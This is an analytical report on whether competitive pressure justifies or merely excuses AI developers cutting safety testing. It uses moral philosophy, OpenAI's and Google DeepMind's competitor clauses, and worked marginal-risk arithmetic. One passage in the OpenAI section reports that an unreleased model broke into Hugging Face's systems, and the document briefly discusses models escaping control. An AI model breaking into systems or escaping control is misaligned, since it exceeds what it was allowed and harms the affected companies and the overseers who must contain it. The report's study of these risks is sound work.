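# Competitive pressure as an excuse for weaker AI safety

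## Justifying weaker safety and excusing it

Competitive pressure is the prospect of losing customers, investment, staff or influence to a rival that moves faster or spends less. It affects AI safety because testing a new system takes time, which a competitor can use to launch first. Leading developers publish policies stating which tests they will run and which safeguards they will put in place before release. Sometimes a developer does less than it should and responds to critics by pointing to rivals that did even less. Bankers and manufacturers gave similar answers to their critics long before AI companies existed, and moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have developed fairly precise ways to judge such answers.

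A plea, in this report, is a developer's appeal to competition in reply to the charge that its safety was too weak. That charge depends on a safety standard, meaning the level of testing and safeguards the developer ought to meet, regardless of what anyone blames it for.

Suppose a developer has publicly promised to test each major model for eight weeks before release. Two weeks into testing its newest model, it learns that a rival is about to launch a comparable one, and the chief executive orders an immediate release. The tests so far have found nothing alarming, but the remaining six weeks of testing never take place. Nobody has threatened the company or ordered it to hurry. The case leaves open how much the company would have lost by waiting, since whether the release was justified or excusable may depend on that.

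When critics ask the chief executive to explain the release, she could say, "It was right, given what our rival was doing," or "It was wrong, but look at the pressure we were under." These answers contradict each other on whether she did anything wrong, though a careful lawyer would let her argue that the release was right and that, if it wasn't, she deserves leniency.

### Four kinds of answer

The usual starting point for telling justifications from excuses is J. L. Austin's *A Plea for Excuses* (1956). Someone accused of doing something bad offers a justification if he admits he did it but argues that it was good, or at least permissible in the circumstances. He offers an excuse if he admits that it was bad but argues that it is unfair to say simply that he did it, perhaps because it was partly an accident or because someone nudged him. Austin's example is a dropped tea-tray. "An emotional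 storm was about to break out" is a justification, because the crash prevented something worse than broken china. "There was a wasp" is an excuse, because the wasp doesn't make it right to drop the tray, but most people would have flinched.

An exemption is a claim that the agent is not the kind of thing anyone can blame. A three-year-old who gives away a secret needs no excuse, because nobody expects a three-year-old to keep one. A mitigation reduces the blame or the penalty but leaves the finding of wrongdoing in place. Austin thought most excuses only mitigate, getting people "out of the fire into the frying pan". A guest who has broken his host's dish, for example, may have no better defence than clumsiness.

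A competition plea fits awkwardly into Austin's scheme. He summed up an excuse as admitting that the act was bad while declining full responsibility for it, and the chief executive can hardly decline responsibility, because she knew what she was doing and decided to do it. In *Duress* (1995), a study of the criminal defence of acting under threat, Finkelstein noticed that Austin's division leaves out the person who accepts responsibility and admits that the deed was bad, but still argues that it was understandable and that nobody should punish her for it. Finkelstein counts this as a kind of excuse, and it is the kind the chief executive needs. The legal philosopher Duff reaches a similar view in *Excuses, Moral and Legal* by separating responsibility, which is having to answer for an act, from liability, which is being open to blame. On this usage, anyone who offers an excuse has already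 admitted responsibility and is giving an answer meant to prevent blame.

"We had no choice" is the most common form of the plea and the hardest to classify as a justification or an excuse. Duff discusses a parent who arrives late at a meeting and says that he "couldn't get away" from his son's teacher. He was physically able to leave but means that he had good enough reason to stay, so he is justifying his lateness, though in an apologetic tone. A developer that says it "couldn't wait" six more weeks will often mean that it had good enough reason not to wait. Its critics should then hold it to the claim that releasing was right, which is harder to defend.

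Real pleas also blur the line between justification and excuse. Dermot Gleeson, former chairman of Allied Irish Banks, told the Irish parliament in 2015 that if his bank had stopped lending during the property bubble, competitors would have taken on all its loan customers within a week, "the competition was so fierce". Silver and Garofalo, who quote him in *Excusing Corporate Wrongdoing and The State of Nature*, remark that this is not quite an admission of wrongdoing or a plea for excuse. Gleeson cited the competition and left listeners to decide what followed from it.

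### What turns on the difference

Some people doubt that distinguishing justification from excuse is worth the trouble, since in court both can end in acquittal. *Justification versus Excuse*, a section of a criminal-law textbook, reports that the drafters of the Model Penal Code, an American model statute, were sceptical that they could draw sensible lines between the two and thought the extra complexity would outweigh the benefit. It also gives the opposing view, that criminal law works as a crude moral compass for people deciding what to do next. This view seems stronger for AI safety, where no jury is involved and other developers watching the eight-week case have releases of their own to plan.

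If the early release was justified, it was permissible, and so is an early release by any other developer in the same position. Early releases can then lead to more of them. A third company that sees two rivals launching early finds itself in the position that justified theirs, and cuts its own testing. To excuse the release is to concede that it was wrong, so an excuse doesn't permit other companies to do the same. A company that reads about the chief executive's excuse and then plans its own two-week test is planning to do something wrong.

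Whether an act is justified or merely excused also affects what outsiders may do about it. Sarch (2024), in *Excuse, justification and collapse*, reports a common legal view that third parties may use force to prevent a merely excused offence but not a justified one, and may help with a justified act but not an excused one. Presumably the people an act endangers may resist it on the same terms. In a dispute over six weeks of testing, the equivalents of force are milder. A hosting company might refuse to run the model, or users might ask a court to halt the release. They need a good reason to do so if the release was justified, because they are obstructing something permissible. If it was only excusable, they may try to stop it, even if they don't blame the chief executive.

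Whether a developer makes amends is an imperfect test of whether it is justifying its weaker safety or excusing it. Paulina Sliwa's *The Power of Excuses* (2019) compares two housemates suspected of breaking a treasured mug. One did not do it and owes nothing. The other broke it by accident, with soapy hands. She has a good excuse, but she still owes an admission, an apology and perhaps a new mug, and her friend would have a fresh complaint if she merely shrugged. By the same reasoning, an excused developer whose untested model harmed someone would still owe that person an explanation and probably compensation, and could reasonably be expected to run the missing tests. But Sliwa allows that even a justified act can leave a duty to explain and apologise, so a developer's apology does not settle which defence it is making.

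On Duff's rough account, a justified act is one that people normally have good reason to avoid, but that reason gives way or loses force in the particular circumstances. When an act is excused, the reason against it held all along. If competitive pressure justifies a shorter test, the obligation to test for eight weeks had an exception for cases like this one. If the pressure only excuses it, there was no exception, and the developer owes the full eight weeks on its next release whatever its rivals are doing.

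The distinction between justifying and excusing may be less stable than it sounds. Sarch imagines a witness who lies in court because a mobster has threatened to slash his face. The law might treat the perjury as wrong but excused, since many people would have done no better. But one could instead say that lying in court under such a credible threat is permissible. Any excuse seems open to being rewritten as a narrow justification in this way. For example, "releasing early is wrong but understandable when a rival is about to launch" would become "releasing early is fine when a rival is about to launch". *Being Fully Excused* raises a related doubt, that considerations which supposedly remove only culpability often change what the person ought to have done.

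Sarch is pessimistic about blocking the slide within morality without committing to a particular theory of what makes acts wrong, but he finds a way to block it in criminal law. A legislature can properly weigh institutional considerations when deciding what to prohibit, but nobody can fairly expect a frightened individual to do the same. Something similar seems true of safety standards. Whoever sets one has to consider what happens if every developer drops six weeks of testing whenever a competitor is close to launch, while the chief executive was deciding about a single release. So the standard can stay strict even where people judge her leniently, although a company with lawyers and a safety team has a weaker claim to leniency than a terrified witness.

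### What an excuse does to blame

Part of the difficulty is that "blame" is ambiguous. Austin pointed out in a footnote that blaming someone for breaking a vase may mean disapproving of the breakage or holding the person responsible for something everyone agrees was bad. People offer a justification in reply to the disapproval and an excuse in reply to the charge of responsibility. Those who accept this distinction still disagree about what happens to the blame when someone has a good excuse.

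Green, in *When is “Everyone's Doing It” A Moral Justification?* (1991), an article on businesses that copy their competitors' bad practices, calls an act excusable when people regard it as impermissible but are prepared to withhold *deserved* blame or punishment because of factors such as incapacity or ignorance. Silver and Garofalo similarly describe excused agents as "blameworthy but not to be blamed". The more common view in criminal-law theory is that an excuse reduces or removes blameworthiness itself. Sarch describes the standard picture as one in which the excused conduct was wrong but the agent was less culpable or not culpable at all, and he uses "culpable" and "blameworthy" as equivalents. Ferzan (2011), in *Justification and Excuse*, reports that people generally understand excuses to concern the actor's blameworthiness.

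The common view has the better of this, I would say on two grounds, were it not that the second cuts only against Green.

People who forgive or pardon someone withhold blame that the person deserves. Baron's *Excuses, Excuses*, an article on how excuses work in everyday life, distinguishes excusing from both. An excuse is supposed to give critics a reason that they must accept, whereas they are free to refuse mercy. Under Green's companion definition, an act is justified when the person who does it merits no blame. If excuses could cancel deserved blame, a fully excused act would count as justified, and Green's distinction between justification and excuse would disappear. Defining justification by the absence of wrongdoing avoids this problem.

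The dispute matters most for the eight-week developer at its next release. Suppose its critics accept the excuse, and a year later the company cuts testing short again. If the company deserved blame the first time and the critics merely held back, they can now blame it for the earlier release. If the excuse removed the blame, they can't, although that release is still evidence of how far the company's promises can be trusted.

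Sliwa argues that excuses change how a person is responsible rather than cancelling their responsibility. A lorry driver who kills a child through no fault of his own deserves no resentment, but he has reason to grieve and apologise in a way that the lorry's manufacturer does not. A man who hits someone in a bar after repeated provocation also has an excuse, but he still deserves some resentment. So someone with a good excuse may deserve very little blame or quite a lot.

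### Why excuses work

Sliwa's explanation starts from the fact that when people see someone do wrong, they normally infer that the person lacked a morally adequate intention at the time. For example, a student who cheats in an exam so as not to disappoint her parents has no wicked motive, and she may have wanted to be honest. But she cannot have been acting on an intention to be truthful, because an intention of that kind, unlike a desire, controls what a person does at the time. An excuse is whatever blocks the inference that the wrongdoer lacked a morally adequate intention. Ignorance can block it, for example when a man stirs poison into a friend's tea with every reason to believe it is sugar, meaning only to sweeten the tea. Exhaustion or terror can also block it, when a person keeps her good intention but loses the self-control to act on it.

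Sliwa argues that giving in to temptation is no excuse. She borrows Austin's story of a diner who takes two portions of ice cream at a college dinner when there is one for each person, which one can do "with calm and even with finesse". The diner has no excuse because he has dropped his good intention. More surprisingly, she says the same about some threats. If someone threatens to harm a man's child unless he steals a wallet, and he coolly works out the risks and steals it, the threat doesn't excuse him, though it may well justify the theft.

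This counts against excusing the chief executive. Companies make release decisions in meetings, using forecasts, which looks much more like the cool theft than like a breakdown. On Sliwa's account, competitive pressure that a company has calmly weighed can support the claim that the release was right, but it can't excuse the release if that claim fails. An honest mistake can be excused, though. Sliwa describes an overworked emergency doctor who gives slightly too much weight to survival over quality of life, and so chooses the wrong treatment while trying to do her best for the patient. She has an excuse that a colleague who picked the same treatment to increase the bill would lack. A chief executive who sincerely judged that two weeks of tests would protect the public, and misjudged it under time pressure, would resemble the overworked doctor, but one who was thinking of market share would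 not.

In *The Power of Care*, Morgan (2025) objects that many people with good excuses had neutral or even bad intentions, and proposes that an excuse instead shows that the person cared as she should have. That would shift attention from the moment of decision to how seriously the developer took the people it was putting at risk, for instance in how it chose which tests to fit into two weeks.

The other explanation is based on fairness. On Baron's account, as Duff reports it, to excuse someone is to accept that the act was wrong, or at least untoward, but to hold that blaming her would be unfair because it was "extremely difficult" for her not to do it. The difficulty may come from something peculiar to her or from a situation in which most people would have struggled. Silver and Garofalo add that people should not blame others for something if they would hope to escape blame for it themselves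 in the same situation.

Duff doubts that difficulty accounts for every excuse, since someone who acts in innocent ignorance did not find it hard to do otherwise. He prefers to ask whether anyone could reasonably have expected the person to act differently, and he stresses that this question is about what it is fair to demand, not what people are likely to do. A survey showing that nine in ten developers would have released early would therefore not establish that waiting was too much to ask, because they might all have found the prize tempting.

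The fairness account and Sliwa's account can lead to opposite conclusions about the same release. Suppose the developer is small and will run out of money within a month if the rival launches first, and its board calmly votes to release. On the fairness account the developer might be excused, since few people would demand that a company accept ruin for the sake of six weeks of tests, though much would depend on how dangerous the model was. On Sliwa's account it has no excuse, because the board voted calmly. Suppose instead that the developer is rich, and its chief executive panics at the news and orders the release against her own settled intention to wait. On Sliwa's account she might be excused, unless she had carelessly let herself get into that state. On the fairness account she would have little excuse, because the company would have lost so little by waiting.

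### The order of questions

When a developer cites competitive pressure to defend a release, it is better to ask whether the release was right before asking whether the pressure excuses it. People who start with the pressure may let sympathy replace an argument that the release was right.

1. What exactly does the developer claim, and about which act? "We had no choice" has to become either "it was right" or "it was wrong, but". If two weeks of testing met the safety standard, the only thing left to answer for is the broken promise.
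2. Did the rival's conduct make the release right? If so, the developer has a justification and needs no excuse, and others in the same position may do what it did.
3. If the release was wrong, was the pressure of a kind and strength that excuses? This depends on what waiting would have cost, and on whether anyone could reasonably expect the developer to bear that cost.
4. Who is making the plea? A company, its chief executive and the engineer who shipped the model may have different defences. Exemption belongs here too, since some people doubt that a company is the kind of thing anyone can blame.
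5. How did the developer come to be under this pressure? Sliwa denies an excuse to people who lose their self-control through their own negligence or recklessness, and a company that helped to start the race it complains of may be in a similar position.
6. How much blame is left, and what does the developer still owe? An answer here can reduce the blame a great deal without taking a day off the eight weeks.

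## What AI developers claim when they point to rivals

AI developers usually point to rivals after a release, when critics ask why it went ahead. Some have also made this argument in advance by including a competitor clause in their safety policies, which lets them relax their safety measures because of what rivals do.

A developer that points to its rivals may be making any of three claims, as the eight-week case shows. The chief executive might say that the rival's model would soon make the same harms possible anyway, so her release added little danger. That is a justification. She might say that waiting would have ruined the company, which is an excuse if she admits that it ought to have waited. Or she might say that the company kept its word, because it had promised eight weeks "unless a competitor is about to launch". She is then denying that the company broke its promise, so she offers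 neither a justification nor an excuse. But the safety standard doesn't depend on what a company promised, and people could fairly blame a developer that had promised no testing and did none.

### OpenAI's conditions for lowering its safeguards

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes how the company tests its models for capabilities that could lead to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. A model reaches the "High" level if, for example, it could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. OpenAI must then have safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk before it releases the model. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development.

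The competitor clause, titled "Marginal risk", is named for the risk that one developer's action adds to the risk that exists anyway. It applies when a rival develops or releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a rival could increase the danger so much that OpenAI's own safeguards would achieve less. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that this has happened, it may lower the safeguards it requires in the same area of capability. A rival's poorly safeguarded biology model would therefore not justify weaker protection against cyberattacks. OpenAI must also judge that the change does not "meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm", publicly acknowledge the change, and remain more protective than the rival, with information to back this up.

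OpenAI is offering a justification here, since none of the conditions concerns its revenue, its investors or its survival. Whether it was close to bankruptcy or hugely profitable, OpenAI could use the clause only if the world stayed about as safe as before. It could also deny that using the clause was a breach, since it published the conditions in advance.

The condition about overall risk provides most of the restraint. The duty to keep safeguards stronger than the rival's is a weak limit alone, because the weaker the rival's safeguards are, the weaker OpenAI's may be. The section gives no figure for a "meaningful" increase in risk, and the people who would judge it work for the company. A group of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, which senior leadership can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees the decisions.

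The clause drew criticism as soon as it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported objections to OpenAI's statement that "we may adjust our requirements" if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. That wording comes from the announcement OpenAI published alongside the framework, and the next sentence of the announcement gives the conditions for an adjustment. Someone who had seen only the quoted line would think OpenAI had left itself more freedom to change its requirements than it had.

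The critics might have done better to look at a less conspicuous passage, which lists four things OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group weighs when deciding whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. One is the "baseline risk from other deployments". The group reviews other companies' models that have crossed the same thresholds, along with any public evidence of how well those companies protect them. Rivals' weak safeguards can therefore affect a release in two ways. OpenAI can announce that it is lowering its own safeguards, or the group can count the higher baseline risk in its ordinary review and find that lighter safeguards are enough. The list does not repeat the conditions that OpenAI publicly admit the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Perhaps OpenAI means those conditions to apply whenever a rival prompts it to relax safeguards, but it doesn't explain how the two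 passages fit together. It does undertake to publish its reasoning for major releases, subject to redactions.

OpenAI is stricter about when a model counts as dangerous. For biological and chemical weapons, it compares the help a model gives with what tools available in 2021 could provide. A rival's careless release in 2026 can't change that baseline, so a model rated High stays High however many similar models are on the market. The rival's conduct can affect only how much protection OpenAI thinks the model needs.

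The clause may not last in this form. On 18 August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would "evolve" the framework. OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, a forthcoming model, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks, and another of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) called the change a rewrite. OpenAI's post does not mention the competitor clause. The clause seems to have still been in force on 1 September, because OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, dated that day, classified Astra as Critical under the existing framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement.

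That episode also shows why the wording of a commitment matters. In 2025 OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached the Critical level. It can tell critics that this was a forecast rather than a promise, because it wrote "expect" instead of "will".

### Rivals in Google DeepMind's test of acceptable risk

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) takes rivals into account at an earlier stage, when the company decides whether a risk is acceptable. If a model becomes capable enough to help someone prepare a chemical attack, Google DeepMind may release it once safeguards have reduced the remaining risk to an acceptable level. To judge whether the risk is acceptable, the company considers how well the safeguards work, how widely it will release the model, how often such attacks have happened, and what other public models can do and how well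 protected they are. If similarly capable models have few safeguards, the company says, "the marginal risk added by our external deployment is likely low".

This is the same justification as OpenAI's, with fewer conditions. The passage does not require the company to announce that a rival's conduct was the deciding factor, or to stay more protective than the rival. It also makes a breach very hard to prove, since a release that passes because other companies are careless still passes the company's own test. Critics would have to object to the test itself.

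Google DeepMind's framework lists other companies' models as a release consideration for some risks, but not for models that could speed up AI research itself or act against their developers' intentions. The framework does not explain the difference. One plausible reason is that refusing to help an attacker achieves less if he can get the same help from another model. A model that acts against its developer's intentions adds a new danger, however many others there are.

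Google DeepMind's rules for preventing model theft also allow comparison with other developers. The company recommends a level of security for each dangerous capability, but it may accept a lower one, for example if its measures "match or exceed" those that protect similar models. Matching others is enough here, whereas OpenAI's clause requires it to do better than the careless rival. Equal security doesn't establish that the added risk is small, since a second poorly protected model gives thieves another opportunity.

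In the framework's overview, Google DeepMind writes more broadly that the social value of some safeguards is "significantly reduced if not broadly applied". It then makes the stronger claim that adopting them would protect society effectively "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection". Under the first claim, a lone developer still has a reason to keep its safeguards, because they retain some value. The second comes close to implying that they are pointless. Google DeepMind doesn't conclude that it may drop them, but a reader could easily draw that conclusion.

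Google DeepMind lists four versions of the framework since May 2024, so this wording may change too. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which assesses developers' safety practices, notes that OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI have all published or updated fuller frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has its own provisions on competitors. In the institute's view, these documents sometimes lack numerical thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear decision authority. All three matter when a developer cites its rivals. A finding that the added risk is low is hard to contest without a numerical threshold, and without an independent auditor, the developer makes that finding itself despite standing to gain from it.

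### Careless rivals and fast rivals

Neither OpenAI's clause nor Google DeepMind's would help the chief executive in the eight-week case. Her rival is about to launch, but nothing suggests that its model is dangerous or badly protected, and OpenAI's clause would require confirming both. Google DeepMind compares its models with ones that are already public, and the rival's model is not. The clauses cover careless competitors, but the usual complaint in a race is about a competitor's speed. A rival that had started earlier and finished its own eight weeks of tests would put her under just as much pressure without giving her any argument about added risk.

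As one would expect, neither company claims in these passages that restraint would ruin it. A policy sets out what the company regards as acceptable conduct, so excuses don't belong in it. If a developer wrote that it might cut its tests short whenever waiting threatened to bankrupt it, it would be claiming in advance that doing so was acceptable, and would need to show that it was.

Claims that a company faced ruin are easier to find in accounts of what companies have already done. Silver and Garofalo cite a case from the philosopher Joseph Heath, in which loopholes in American regulation around 2009 gave paper manufacturers an incentive to burn more fossil fuel. The firms did so to avoid bankruptcy, although the environmental harm was clear. Anyone defending them would probably concede the harm and ask what else they could have been expected to do.

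### What OpenAI tells regulators

OpenAI wrote a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements. It serves as the company's published safety framework under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It sets a much lower threshold for the harms it covers, including any single incident that kills more than 50 people or does $1 billion of damage. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, OpenAI does not release the model until further measures have reduced it.

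This second policy has no clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards because a rival has weak ones. OpenAI may draw on "insights from other deployed models" when it assesses a risk. The policy also refers to an appendix of the European code on models that are "similarly safe or safer", but only to decide when OpenAI can skip an update to a safety report.

The absence of a competitor clause from OpenAI's legal document is weak evidence about what the law allows. OpenAI may have thought that such a clause would be unlawful, unnecessary, or unwise to show a regulator, and a company's account of how it complies doesn't determine what a court would accept. But the absence does affect what OpenAI could plausibly argue. OpenAI describes the *Preparedness Framework* as its own approach, which may go beyond what the law requires. If it relaxed a safeguard under that framework's competitor clause,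 it would still have to satisfy the legal document, in which it hasn't told regulators that a rival's conduct might lead it to lower its safeguards.

### Dermot Gleeson's testimony

OpenAI and Google DeepMind at least set out their reasoning. Gleeson's answer to the Irish parliament is harder to classify, because he gave several reasons in a few sentences without saying what each was meant to show. Critics had faulted Allied Irish Banks for lending too much to property developers before the 2008 financial crisis. In the passage that Silver and Garofalo quote, he began by saying that "No bank could stop a bubble", so restraint by one lender would have made no difference. This could support a justification. He then imagined the bank deciding to stop lending because of some "amazing piece of insight or wisdom which we certainly didn't have", a claim of ignorance that would normally be an excuse.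 He also said that stopping would have damaged the bank, which sounds like an excuse based on pressure. His remark about competitors taking the customers could support either a justification or an excuse, since it implies both that someone would have made the loans anyway and that his bank would have lost the business.

These reasons do not combine well. If the bank didn't realise its lending was dangerous, it had no wish to stop, so competition wasn't what kept it lending. If it did realise, Gleeson can't plead ignorance. He also conceded that stopping would have hurt the bank "not as much as the crash did". In hindsight, then, restraint would have been better even for the bank, so it is hard to argue that it was too much to ask.

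Vagueness is one obstacle to classifying such pleas, and disagreement among scholars is another. Silver and Garofalo compare competitive markets to Hobbes's state of nature, in which people have no common authority to protect them from one another. They report that Green regards people in that condition as justified, Heath regards them as excused, and Hobbes's own text contains support for both views.

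### Signs that a plea is changing

A developer may offer both defences as alternatives, but it makes a mistake if it uses evidence for one to support the other. Suppose the chief executive says, "We had no choice, and it was the responsible thing to do," and then describes anxious investors and the rival's launch date. This is evidence of pressure, but it doesn't show that the release was responsible.

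A developer who argues that her model adds little risk is making a claim about harm to the public. Evidence for it would compare the harm people could do with her model to the harm they could do with models already available. If she is asked for that comparison and answers with forecasts of lost customers, she is talking about her company's losses, and has moved from justifying her decision to excusing it without admitting that anything was wrong. She may also cite the wording of the policy, but that doesn't answer the question of safety.

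A developer's advertising can also undermine its claim that a new model adds little risk because similar ones exist. Google DeepMind's reasoning applies only if other public models are "similarly capable". A developer that makes this claim to critics while telling customers that its model can do what no other can needs to explain how both can be true. Sometimes it can, because a model may be the best at writing software but ordinary at chemistry.

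When a developer blames competitive pressure for weaker safety, what it does next is often more informative than how it phrased the plea. If it believes it did wrong under pressure, it has reason to want the pressure removed. Companies sometimes mention rivals for that purpose. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, praises competition for driving progress and proposes a starting point for shared safety standards, but it isn't such a plea because OpenAI isn't defending weaker safety. A developer that pleads pressure and then opposes any common rule that would relieve it gives critics reason to doubt that pressure was its motive, unless it has a separate objection to the rule.

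## Does a rival's conduct make weaker safety right?

A rival's bad conduct is not enough to justify shortening a test. A developer must also show that the rival would pose a risk whatever the developer does, and that the developer's weaker safety adds little to that risk. If it adds a noticeable amount, the developer must show that staying in the race prevents something worse.

People often confuse three arguments for releasing a model early because of a rival, though each needs different evidence. The marginal-risk argument is that an early release adds hardly any danger because the rival's model already exists. The replaceability argument, usually put as "if we don't do it, someone else will", is that the same harm would happen even if the developer held back. The lesser-evil argument is that the release does add danger, but waiting would lead to worse.

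A developer can't simply combine these excuses. If another company would do the same harm in its place, the developer's presence isn't preventing anything worse. And if its model is nothing special, the developer needs to explain why its place at the frontier matters so much.

### What the early release adds

In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) say that measuring marginal risk is generally sensible and easier than measuring total risk. But they object to companies using competitors' models as the baseline. They say an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to let it relax its safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

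Suppose, in favor of the chief executive in the eight-week case, that her rival is careless as well as fast, and that its model adds 2 percentage points to the yearly probability of a disaster. Suppose also that her own model would add 0.1 points after eight weeks of testing and 0.5 after two. The total is then 2.1 points if she waits and 2.5 if she releases early. That 0.4-point increase would be the same if the rival's model added 20 points or none.

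The 0.4 points look small next to the rival's 2. The philosopher Jonathan Glover calls this sort of mistake a size illusion in his 1975 essay *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Someone who could save one person from a famine may feel that it hardly matters because so many others will starve, but saving a life matters just as much in a famine as anywhere else. If the disaster in the example would kill 10,000 people, 0.4 points comes to 40 expected deaths a year.

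The chief executive's best reply is that the two models' risks overlap. A terrorist who can already get help from the rival's model gains little from hers, so she may be adding much less than 0.4. This is the sound part of the marginal-risk argument, but it concerns how to estimate the figure. The 0.4 already allows for overlap, because each number here stands for what one model adds while the other is on the market. She can't discount it again on the ground that the rival is worse.

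How much the risks overlap depends on the kind of harm. For deliberate misuse, Williams and colleagues argue that a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding risk only if attackers knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving dangerous medical advice, become more likely as more people use poorly protected models. With loss of control, the risks may not overlap, since two models that each have a 1 per cent chance of escaping roughly double the probability that at least one escapes.

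### Taking risk away from the rival

The rival's carelessness does help the chief executive's case if releasing early draws people away from the rival's model. Suppose that the rival's risk falls in proportion as its users leave, and that her own risk of 0.5 points already includes whatever those users add to it. She then breaks even if the early release draws away a fifth of the rival's users, which removes 0.4 points of the rival's risk. Users she would have won anyway by launching six weeks later don't count toward that fifth.

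That is a lot for a six-week lead to achieve. If the rival's risk is spread evenly over the year, about 0.23 points of it fall within those six weeks, so she would fall short even if she took all of its users for that time. To make up the difference, she would also have to keep about a tenth of those users for the rest of the year, counting only people who would not have come to her after a later launch. This could happen in a market where customers rarely switch, but she would need evidence that hers is one.

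The people she most needs to draw away from the rival are the least likely to switch. Someone who wants help with a weapon will look for the model that refuses least, and he can still use that model after a more careful company launches its own. So even if her product sells very well, the worst of the rival's risk might remain.

An early release could also make the rival more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing to build artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most kinds of work, makes opponents more likely to race too. If the chief executive's launch led her rival to cut its own tests and add another 0.2 points, she would have to displace 0.6 points to break even.

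### Five developers with the same argument

Suppose five developers are in the chief executive's position, with the same careless rival and the same figures, and each cuts its tests to two weeks. All five can still truthfully say that the rival is four times as dangerous as any one of them, but together they add 2.5 points of risk, compared with 0.5 from one developer. The extra 2 points equal the entire risk from the rival and raise the total from 2.5 points to 4.5. Adding probabilities overstates the total slightly. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is about 4.4 per cent.

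Their comparisons become more flattering if they release one after another and each measures itself against whatever is already on the market.

| Order of release | Risk already on the market (points) | Risk the developer adds (points) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2.0 | 0.5 | 25.0% |
| Second | 2.5 | 0.5 | 20.0% |
| Third | 3.0 | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| Fourth | 3.5 | 0.5 | 14.3% |
| Fifth | 4.0 | 0.5 | 12.5% |

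If a rule against increases of 15 per cent or more took effect after the third release, the fourth and fifth developers would pass it, although their models are as dangerous as the first three. Had the rule applied from the start, it would have stopped all five, because the risk on the market would have stayed at 2 points. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* uses the term "post-AI baseline" for a starting point that includes the riskiest models already available. With a pre-AI baseline, such as the technology of 2023, each of the five would be responsible for the same 0.5 points. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers use very different baselines, so two companies can both report a low marginal risk and mean quite different things.

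Glover illustrates how people dismiss their own small share of a harm. In his story, a hundred armed bandits raid a village, and each takes one villager's lunch. A week later they return with some moral qualms, and each bandit instead takes one bean from each of the villagers' hundred bowls, which hold a hundred beans apiece. Nobody can notice the loss of one bean, so each bandit believes he has harmed no one, but the villagers have again lost their lunch. Glover responds with the principle of divisibility, which holds that each person who contributes to such a harm is responsible for his fraction of it.

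*Making No Difference* (2019), a set of notes from a Pomona College ethics class, includes a student objection that a person's share of a harm may be too small to show that they did wrong, as with one resident's share of Los Angeles's air pollution. The objection has some force against Glover, but it doesn't help the five developers, because each is responsible for a fifth of the extra risk, or 40 expected deaths a year.

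### "If we don't, someone else will"

The replaceability argument says that the developer adds no harm, because the harm would have happened without it. Glover's main example is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if nobody did this work, but he says, correctly, that someone else will take the job if he refuses. Glover thinks that people who judge acts by their consequences will find this argument hard to answer. He also finds it alarming, because it would seem to excuse a hired killer too, since someone else is always willing to do the killing.

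Politicians defend arms sales to oppressive regimes in the same way. In *Selling Arms and Expressing Harm*, Christensen calls this the inconsequence argument, because it relies on the claim that the sale leaves the regime's victims no worse off than they would be without it. He argues that it often fails to justify the sale.

The argument fits jobs and arms sales better than it fits AI releases. The laboratory has one vacancy, and a regime that wants a thousand rifles will buy about a thousand from somebody. But the rival in the eight-week case launches whether or not the chief executive does, so her release adds a second model and doesn't replace the rival's. If she says that customers would otherwise have used the rival's model, she is again claiming displacement and needs to say how much of the rival's use her model would displace.

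Even with jobs, replacement can run in a chain. Todd (2012), in a thesis on career choice, points out that whoever misses out on one job may take another and displace someone there. Customers who can't get the chief executive's model might likewise go to the rival, keep an older model or do without for six weeks.

Glover thinks the common retort to the scientist, "what if everyone did that?", fails. He relies on the philosopher David Lyons, who argued that the question has to include the relevant circumstances. If every qualified scientist accepted such a job whenever an equally qualified one would otherwise have taken it, the outcome would be the same. The five developers can't use Lyons's reply, because none of them is taking another's place and the risks they create add up.

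Glover answers the scientist by pointing to the side effects of refusing the job. The scientist might be free to do useful research, and refusing on principle might slightly change what his colleagues think of the work. He could also campaign against chemical weapons without looking like a hypocrite. Some side effects feed on themselves, as when people sell a currency because they see others selling it. Glover calls these spirals. He admits that most people's refusals attract little notice, whereas one by someone as famous as Bertrand Russell could matter a great deal. A leading AI developer is more like Russell than the unknown scientist, since it has only a few close competitors and they watch what it does.

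Some economic models support the idea that rivals would respond to restraint. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide their resources between speed and safety. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* reports that if one firm can credibly commit to going slower, its competitors should slow down as well. In Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), however, rivals slow down only partly when one company restrains itself, and they need not slow down at all if the rewards of winning take a different form. His illustrative figures give a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe when three companies race and 4.1 per cent when a common rule binds them all, and he concludes that one company's restraint achieves much less than such a rule.

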